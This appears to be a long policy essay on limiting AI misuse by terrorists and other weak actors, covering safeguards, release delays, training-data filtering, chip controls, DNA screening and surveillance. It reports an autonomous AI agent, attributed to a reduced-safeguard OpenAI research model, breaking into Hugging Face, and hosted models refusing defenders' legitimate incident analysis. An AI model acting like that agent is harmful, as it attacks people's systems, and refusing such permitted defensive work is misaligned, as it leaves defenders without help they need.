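A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests and can also add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. If somebody gets around a safeguard, the company can fix it for every user at once.

Safeguards slow people down more reliably than they stop them. The GAO's investigators and Boko Haram's trained users both got past the safeguards on popular chatbots. But Anthropic found malicious hacking only on its less capable models, perhaps because stronger safeguards on its more capable models pushed hackers toward weaker tools. Anthropic may also have missed anyone who fooled those stronger safeguards.

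Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around its classifiers. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding at least as many serious weaknesses on its own as hundreds of these outsiders had found combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October with an automated system. It compared the system with tests of its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. The company hopes such methods will eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams. Finding weaknesses lets Anthropic fix them, but does not show that the classifiers would withstand an attack by a state.

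Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its staff needed AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, but the hosted models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the break-in.

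A trusted-user program tries to solve this problem by giving people with verified identities access to abilities that a company blocks for everyone else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which describes the Hugging Face case, suggests an emergency version for people responding to an attack. Permission would cover one incident, the work would happen in an isolated workspace, and someone would review the records afterwards. Nobody knows how often hosted models refuse legitimate defenders or how long it takes to get an exception, so it is hard to say how much this would help.

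Identity checks should work best against a lone novice, who may not want to attach a real name to questions about weapons. They are weaker against a group, because one member or supporter with a clean record can open an account for everyone. Foreign operatives, for example, supplied ISWAP with paid subscriptions. North Korean workers get through live job interviews with false names and altered faces, so an AI company's sign-up form is unlikely to stop them.

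### Delaying a release

A developer can also hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, or let selected defenders use it first. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages and published the largest version 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it began offering the model online.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

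The company separately delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay.

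A pause by one company keeps an ability from attackers only until another company offers something as good. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic held a model back for six months and a rival released an equally capable one after two, attackers would be delayed by two months at most. Anthropic would still have six months to improve its classifiers, so its model would be harder to misuse when it came out.

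Amodei wants legislation that could apply such pauses to the whole industry, and suggests that a federal center could decide when one is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland replies that slowing only American companies would not give enough time, because their lead over China is too short. His piece is mainly about making superintelligence safe, which he thinks needs many years of slowdown. Preparing for weak actors may need a shorter delay, but a foreign release would end that delay too.

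Giving defenders a head start works only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calculates the chance of this as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where τ is the length of the head start in years, defenders take 1/μ years on average to install protection, and attackers take 1/λ years on average to find a substitute. With the paper's illustrative figures, defenders need about five months and attackers a little over a year. A three-month head start then succeeds about 42 percent of the time and a two-year one about 72 percent. If defenders need two years and attackers only three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time, and extending it hardly helps.

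How fast defenders act therefore matters as much as how long the delay lasts. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software flaws found with AI and passes them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It has begun receiving reports, but the announcement did not cover how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

### Removing dangerous material from training

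Someone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals, but this does not give the model knowledge it never learned. Developers can therefore try to make an open-weight model safer by filtering its training data.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the training data and to security exercises in a later stage, in which the model practiced tasks. The company removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming work.

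Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. It gave the model the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of each program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores, all of which come from Moonshot.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
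| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The filtered model failed on 19 percent of the tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 percent. But the unfiltered model scored 57 percentage points higher than K3, and filtering removed less than 10 points of that gain, so anyone who switches from K3 to the released version still gets a much better hacking tool.

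The filtering hinders some attacks more than others. If an attack needs five exploits in a row to work, and each succeeds at the average rate in Moonshot's test, filtering cuts the chance of success from 61 to 35 percent. If the attacker needs only one of two exploits to work, the chance falls from 99 to 96 percent. An attacker can also download DeepSeek's model, so filtering by one company is less effective than filtering by all companies.

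A well-funded group or a state might be able to undo the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. Since K3 is free to download, others could attempt similar training with the security material left in. They would need people who know how to train large models and a lot of computing power, which rules out nearly all novices.

Hacking is hard to filter because a model that can repair a program has already learned much about how programs break. Filtering may work better on specialized areas of biology that few ordinary users ask about, but Moonshot's test did not cover them.

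Moonshot aimed only to keep its open weights from advancing the limits of AI hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Filtering may also be more useful than refusals here, since The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped British and American government testers with hacking tasks without objecting.

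### Theft, copying and chips

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer can no longer control how the thief uses the model. A lone novice is unlikely to break into a leading AI company and could not run the largest models at home. A state could do both. If it then leaked the weights or passed them to a group it supports, the danger from weak actors would grow.

The size of a model's files helps defenders somewhat. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three hours. If a company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying them would take 13 days, and security staff would have much longer to notice.

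A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to Forkast, the White House has accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, and Anthropic had earlier complained about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, abilities from a carefully guarded model ended up in one that anybody can download. Identity checks may therefore matter more for stopping large-scale copying than for catching individual terrorists.

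Export controls restrict sales of the most powerful chips to slow the training of rival models. Officials can count chips and inspect shipments, so these rules are easier to enforce than rules about software use. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that this convenience has led American officials to treat computing power as a measure of danger. Chinese companies have trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the controls. Narrow military systems need far less computing power. Ukraine runs models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware with roughly one-fourteenth the computing power of Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip.

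Chip controls do almost nothing to keep drone guidance software from an armed group. Gupta and Reddie propose instead judging AI systems by what they can do, using regularly updated tests of abilities that matter for weapons.

American policy has also changed too often for anyone to judge its long-term effect. The government issued worldwide rules on chips and model weights in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind them. In December 2025 it allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved customers in China. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement" on the goal of the controls.

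The controls mainly affect weak actors indirectly. They may delay the next Chinese open-weight model, but they cannot stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained, or keep a state like North Korea from running it.

### The dispute over open-weight models

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a mathematical model to compare four policies: keeping an AI model hosted, giving defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing them immediately with safeguards, and publishing them immediately with almost no safeguards. It weighs the benefits of access against the harm from attacks, including irreversible losses.

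Its main claim is that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something as good elsewhere. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders do, withholding the model gives the attackers more time to use the ability than the defenders have.

The chance that someone has found a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where 1/λ is their average wait. The table applies the paper's illustrative waiting times to a model that its developer withholds for a year. The last column shows the share of each group that would have gained the ability from an immediate release.

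| Group | Average wait | Has a substitute after a year | Would have gained from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

In this example, release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Many of the weak actors considered here are closer to opportunistic attackers, so the proposition supports openness better when the threat is states and rich criminal groups than when it is lone novices.

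But the table probably exaggerates how long a novice has to wait. The calculation treats each group's search as independent, whereas a comparable open-weight release would give every group a substitute on the same day. If companies keep publishing such models, a novice who can afford to run or rent one waits about as long as the open-weight lag.

People who favor openness point to defenders like Hugging Face's staff, who needed a model that no outside company could switch off. Moonshot argues that open models let small teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. Volunteers and local staff know their own systems better than a distant AI company does, and with an open model they can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But small defenders may lack the hardware to run some open models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running Kimi K3, far more than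 a small hospital is likely to own.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can withdraw it the same day. Copies of an open-weight model can run for years on computers with no internet connection, and people may find dangerous uses that the developer never tested.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests that even removable safeguards are worth including, because they deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. They are less effective once someone else has removed them and shared the altered model, as with the two that Tech Against Terrorism tested.

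Under the standard assumptions in the paper's model, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 1.7 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. The paper then varied 13 of the assumptions across 2,048 combinations. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, a head start in 31 percent, hosted access in 18 percent and release with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These figures are not probabilities that a policy is right, because the ranges tested for the assumptions were themselves assumed. The share for hosted access fell to 8 percent with narrower ranges and rose to 32 percent with wider ones.

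The result depended heavily on how much harm opportunistic attackers do. When that harm was in the lowest quarter of its range, hosted access was best in only 2.5 percent of combinations, compared with 38 percent when it was in the highest quarter. This suggests different policies for different abilities. A model that finds software flaws also helps people fix them, so there is a reasonable case for releasing it after giving defenders a head start. Detailed help with making a contagious disease would be useful to far fewer defenders, and a single misuse could be disastrous, so the case for withholding it is much stronger.

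### Nonproliferation or time to adapt

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar distinction on a larger scale, proposing to spread AI tools that favor defense and restrict those that favor attack. The proposal follows the example of nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and the materials for them. Governments would keep track of advanced chips, AI companies would protect their model weights from theft, and safeguards would keep the public from using the most dangerous abilities. The case for keeping these abilities out of reach is strongest with terrorists, because the threats of retaliation that restrain states may not deter people who are ready to die.

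The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a real bottleneck, and that enforcing nonproliferation still took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Chips are only a partial bottleneck for training large AI models, and copying a model's weights costs almost nothing once a company has published them.

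Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restrictions can only delay attackers' access to dangerous AI abilities. The cost of reaching any given level of AI ability keeps falling, so more people can reach it. Keeping it from all of them would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and the people who use them. She would focus on "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines these as the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available, which society can use to prepare.

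*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

The evidence on open-weight models supports Toner's view that most restrictions are temporary. The buffer for hacking was recently about four to seven months, which is long enough for a large software company to fix many flaws but probably not for a hospital to replace its old equipment. The buffer for biology is harder to estimate, because an attacker needs more than a good answer from a chatbot.

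But restriction also helps create the buffer, because nobody would have time to prepare if every frontier developer published its weights on the first day. Toner and the supporters of nonproliferation can agree on withholding the most dangerous abilities at first. They disagree about whether governments should then try to keep those abilities scarce, or accept that they will spread and focus on physical controls and other defenses.

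### Cooperation between the United States and China

American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so an attacker refused by one country's chatbots can try the other's. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in the Brookings collection and proposes that the two governments agree on common guidelines for what models may say about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons. He also suggests sharing information about people who try to misuse AI, including example prompts, and setting up emergency hotlines. An attacker might make an attack on one country look as if it came from the other, and a quick call could prevent retaliation against the wrong target.

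In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes White House moves, announced in September, to establish an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline may stop a crisis from growing, but an attack may already have happened by the time anyone uses it.

Qi Haotian thinks cooperation is achievable if it starts small, with specific dangers and similar safety practices in each country, and does not hold back development elsewhere. He also wants the two powers to help poorer countries, many of which cannot enforce rules against AI misuse on their own.

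Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear programs, which have large, distinctive sites, and governments have failed to agree on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He believes such measures are likely to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and suggests that China and Taiwan need to find a workable way to coexist.

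Common guidelines would do most to stop novices who use hosted chatbots. They would do less about open-weight models, because China's rules for public AI services give it no power to recall copies abroad. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish results like Moonshot's, comparing models trained with and without dangerous data, which could help with open-weight models. Both governments could request this without revealing secrets to each other.

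Sharing information would be more useful against organized groups. Boko Haram's AI units held accounts with several American companies and used China's DeepSeek, so a warning from one provider could have helped the others find them. Cooperation will be easier on terrorism than on hacking, because a hacking investigation could lead back to people working for the American or Chinese government.

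## Making attacks harder to carry out and less harmful

If know-how spreads despite limits on access to AI models, defenders have to stop attacks at the other steps: intent, materials, execution and secrecy. In the earlier five-step example, AI that made the know-how certain doubled the attacker's chance of success from about 3 to 6 in 100. If defenders then lower the attacker's chance at each of the other four steps from 50 to 40 percent, the overall chance falls to about 2.6 in 100, lower than before AI helped. Several modest defenses can therefore make up for the loss of a strong one. A society can also limit the harm from attacks that succeed.

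### Materials and DNA orders

Nuclear weapons show how much material controls can do. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that a crude nuclear bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the nuclear material. A physicist who read the interview then worked out such a design, according to Nielsen. Yet no terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb, largely because none has obtained enough of the material.

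In biology, the nearest equivalent is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order for laboratories working on things like vaccines and crops. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening.

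The United States has since adopted a partial requirement. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring everyone who receives federal money for life science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirm their customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

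The policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, and it only encourages manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines. NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding, and a future president could revise the policy.

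Making screening universal would take a law. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The bill calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a more comprehensive system. The House has its own bill. Unless they pass first, both bills will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and supporters would have to introduce them again.

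The EU has no law that requires screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed one as part of a European Biotech Act, which mainly aims to make the EU's health biotechnology industry more competitive (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *European biotech act*). The proposal lists technologies and DNA sequences that would need controls, according to EESC (2026), an opinion from an EU advisory committee. Health ministers first debated the proposal in June 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*).

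RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compared three policies the EU could adopt.

| Policy | Who would have to comply | Estimated net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Nobody | €193 million |
| Condition of EU research funding | Funded researchers and their suppliers | €1.1 billion |
| EU-wide law | All suppliers and professional users | €4.6 billion |

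The middle option resembles the new American policy, so a rule tied to public money may miss most of the possible benefit. RAND estimates that the law would return €6 for every €1 spent, which implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year, including the value of research that screening delays or drives abroad. The benefit figures come from a model of rare disasters, not from measurement, and depend on how likely one thinks such disasters are. RAND's funding included a gift from Sentinel Bio, a foundation that promotes DNA screening.

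An attacker needs only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, so the share of suppliers that screen matters as well as the share of DNA they make. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) cites an industry group's estimate that its members, who have agreed to screen, account for about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen.

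Sentinel Bio's goal for 2030 is for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent to recognize dangerous orders in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 percent screen and 90 percent of those recognize a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28 percent chance of getting the order filled. After a refusal, the attacker can try another supplier unless the first one reports the order and the police act quickly, so reporting may matter as much as refusing.

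Screening software is generally cheap, and most of the expense is paying skilled staff to review flagged orders, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). RAND assumed €100 for each flagged order but noted that some companies put a customer check at $20. Poor countries could probably afford this. Zakaria and colleagues found that suppliers there often operate without screening rules because their governments have not yet considered the issue, not because anyone opposes it. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to the American market.

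Material controls do less against ordinary attacks, since guns and bomb ingredients are much easier to find than nuclear material. The EU restricts public sales of some chemicals used in explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases, which at least gives the police a chance to notice a plot.

### Software repairs and drone defenses

Defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, but installing the fixes usually takes longer than writing them. Suppose a company needs 10 days to write a fix and its customers need another 50 to install it. If AI cuts the writing time to one day, the flaw stays unpatched for 51 days instead of 60. If AI instead halves the installation time by testing the update faster, the flaw stays unpatched for 35 days.

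This kind of protection can reach poor countries at little cost, because a phone or browser in Lagos can receive the same automatic update as one in London. It does not help people whose old equipment no longer gets updates. A frontier model broke into Britain's hardest simulated network for $168. At that price, a bank could check its own systems cheaply, but a rural clinic would still need someone to act on the results.

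Drone defense costs more because every site needs its own. Ten Sting interceptors at each of 100 bases would cost $1.4 million at the manufacturer's price, not counting radar and training. Nigeria spends billions of dollars a year on defense and security and could afford that, though ten interceptors would not stop a 25-drone attack like the one at Gao. A poorer army could start with smoke grenades, which gave soldiers some protection at little cost in Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation.

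### Detecting plots

AI companies can see some attackers typing out their plans, but those conversations are hard to pick out from everyone else's. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and one in a million is planning an attack. If software flags 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, it flags 900 plotters and about a million innocent people. If human reviewers then clear 99 percent of the innocent people and keep 90 percent of the plotters, the police receive nearly 11,000 reports, about 1 in 13 of which concerns a real plotter. Police in rich countries may be able to handle that many, but about 10,000 innocent people, including novelists and students, would have come under suspicion.

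Flagged DNA orders are better leads than flagged chatbot conversations, because far fewer people order dangerous sequences than ask a chatbot about weapons. The new American policy requires screeners to report these orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, wrote in December 2026 that the US government was only slowly recognizing terrorists' use of AI. She wants governments, intelligence services and AI developers to work more closely together and keep researching the problem, according to Small Wars Journal. She also told HSToday that a safeguard counts only if it survives "contact with the real threat". Testers could, for instance, imitate a trained team that moves between several companies' chatbots, as Boko Haram's AI units did, instead of checking one model with one question at a time. In the Washington Examiner,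 Hersman similarly urges governments and companies to look now for the everyday planning that terrorists already do with AI.

The countries with the most to gain may be the least prepared. According to ADF (2026), few if any countries have policies ready for the threats AI presents. The Nigerian government can receive a warning from an AI company at almost no cost, but the warning is useful only if somebody trustworthy can reach the suspect in time.

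### Limiting the damage

Keeping a spare is often the cheapest way to limit damage. A hospital that keeps a recent copy of its records disconnected from its network, and has practiced restoring them, is much harder to extort.

With a contagious disease, most of the benefit comes from finding it early. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means the response begins with one-sixteenth as many people infected. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) use COVID-19 as a stress test of disease monitoring and examine what failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further and calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat.

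An early warning does little good without medicines, protective equipment and hospital beds. The United States spends about $1 billion a year on its national medical stockpile, or roughly $3 per resident. Governments in the poorest countries spend around $10 per person a year on all health care, so spending the same amount per person on a stockpile would take almost a third of their health budgets. They could share regional stockpiles or rely on donors, but donors tend to serve their own people first. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

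According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Unlike the other measures here, this spending also helps in natural epidemics, so it is useful even if no terrorist ever releases a disease.

### Developing protection first

Many of these measures depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It can work even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. Suppose a new weapon would arrive in ten years and a defense against it in fifteen. If the weapon were delayed by two years and the defense sped up by three, both would arrive in twelve years.

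Some of Bostrom's recommendations are easy to accept, such as refusing to work on biological weapons and investing in better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Others would have drawbacks. For example, he advises people to think twice before accelerating the development of DNA synthesis machines, which are also useful for making vaccines. AI that finds software flaws is even harder to classify as protective or dangerous, because it helps whichever side uses it first. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its dangers.

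Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version in 2023 that he calls d/acc. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization and democracy, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants faster progress on protections, such as cleaner indoor air and encrypted communication, that people can use without giving more power to a central authority. He puts less weight than Bostrom on holding technologies back and more on getting markets to supply protection.

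Nielsen thinks neither of them has solved that last problem. Protection is largely a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little. By RAND's figures, a DNA supplier that spends €1 million on screening might prevent €6 million of harm, but nearly all of that benefit goes to strangers, and competitors that don't screen can charge less.

A law that binds every supplier removes this disadvantage, which helps explain why major American DNA companies have endorsed one. Nielsen also considers an "AI danger tax", under which developers would pay for the harm their models cause, including models they release for free. But a tax is easier to set for harm that has already happened than for a catastrophe that might happen. Some open models also bring large benefits to people who never pay for them, and an anonymous group of volunteers would be hard to tax.

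Nielsen's broader worry about all such plans is that if the answer to dangerous technology is always more technology, power keeps moving toward the people who know how to build it.

### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom doubts that measures like these would be enough if mass destruction became truly easy, and proposes two much more drastic ones. The first is preventive policing effective enough to stop any individual or small group from committing a seriously illegal act, including people whom no punishment would deter. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, because policing at home would not be enough if a neighboring country let anyone build a weapon of mass destruction.

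Bostrom illustrates what intensive policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor them. He treats it as an extreme measure for an extreme case. Whether it would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether officers could tell them apart from innocent activity.

The policing would have to be extremely reliable. In the earlier example of a million people able to attack, about one person tries each year, with a 10 percent chance of success. If police stopped 99 percent of those attempts, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would still be about 5 percent.

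Huemer reaches a similar conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny*, although he is generally a libertarian and invites readers to find a better answer. He rejects controls on particular technologies because nobody can foresee every danger, and he thinks defense generally loses to attack. The only option he sees left is to monitor everyone constantly, especially government officials, so that others can intervene when somebody starts trying to destroy the world.

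An anonymous reader objected that the state has historically been the best tool a small group could have for destroying whole peoples, so a stronger state is itself an existential risk. Huemer replied that this was "certainly true" but that it did not explain how to stop dangerous individuals. Both are right, and they disagree about which danger is larger. If monitoring cut the yearly risk from weak actors from 1 percent to 0.1 percent but added a 1 percent yearly risk of a lasting global tyranny, it would be a bad trade. Nobody can estimate either risk well, but many governments have murdered their own citizens on a vast scale, and no lone attacker has ever destroyed a civilization. Global governance would make tyranny more dangerous, because a tyrannical world government would have no foreign rivals and its victims would have nowhere to flee.

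Nielsen is wary of Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are other solutions, but he asks whether surveillance could be designed to suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms and privacy at least as good as people have today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

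Nielsen's main reason for hope is that few people have tried to design surveillance that is hard to abuse. Secret police forces usually answered to the regime they served, with little outside oversight and no competition. A better system could divide the work among organizations with different motives, so that no single one could easily abuse it. Nielsen also notes that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, knew about a typical citizen, yet large technology companies have done less harm with such information than he would have predicted in 2000. This is fairly weak evidence because Apple, unlike the Stasi, cannot imprison people.

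He has not designed such a system. DNA screening is perhaps a small example, since software checks the orders, people look only at the flagged ones, and nobody needs to follow the customers around. That works because dangerous DNA passes through a limited number of suppliers. A weapon made from glass, metal and a battery, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes", would have no such checkpoint, so it would be much harder to keep surveillance this limited.

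### Deterrence and fragile states

Less drastic measures can still affect whether people want to attack. Deterrence requires attribution, or working out who was responsible. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution of biological attacks as a form of deterrence in itself. Attribution can be slow. The FBI took nearly seven years to name a suspect for the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Attribution also achieves little unless punishment follows. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2025 Bybit theft within five days, but the United States had few ways left to punish it.

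Resilience can also deter attackers, because an attack that is likely to fail is less attractive. A comment quoted in ADF Magazine suggests that well-funded groups and states are more likely to be put off by higher costs or a greater risk of being caught. This fits the earlier evidence that terrorist groups fear failure. Deterrence is less likely to work on a nihilist who expects to die, and the best chance of stopping such a person may be a relative, teacher or doctor who notices in time.

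Governments can also give people a way out of armed groups. Nigeria has run a rehabilitation program for former Boko Haram fighters since 2016. Losing a technician weakens the group more than losing an ordinary fighter, because the group is short of skilled people.

Fragile states need practical help as well as rules. In its AI strategy, the African Union asks its members to adopt safety standards and regulate advanced systems, according to GNET (2025), but a government that cannot pay its police cannot enforce such rules. Practical help would include training investigators, guarding laboratories and equipping bases against drones. Donors would have to accept that a government may use the same tools against its opponents, as Somalia's could with the cameras in Mogadishu.

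Outsiders have had mixed results in securing the weapons of governments that were losing control. The American program that began as the Soviet Union collapsed helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads, with the cooperation of the governments that held them. It typically cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In Syria, an international operation in 2013 and 2014 removed about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons material that the government had declared, which kept it away from the armed groups fighting in the civil war. But the operation could not remove what the government had hidden, and inspectors later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again.
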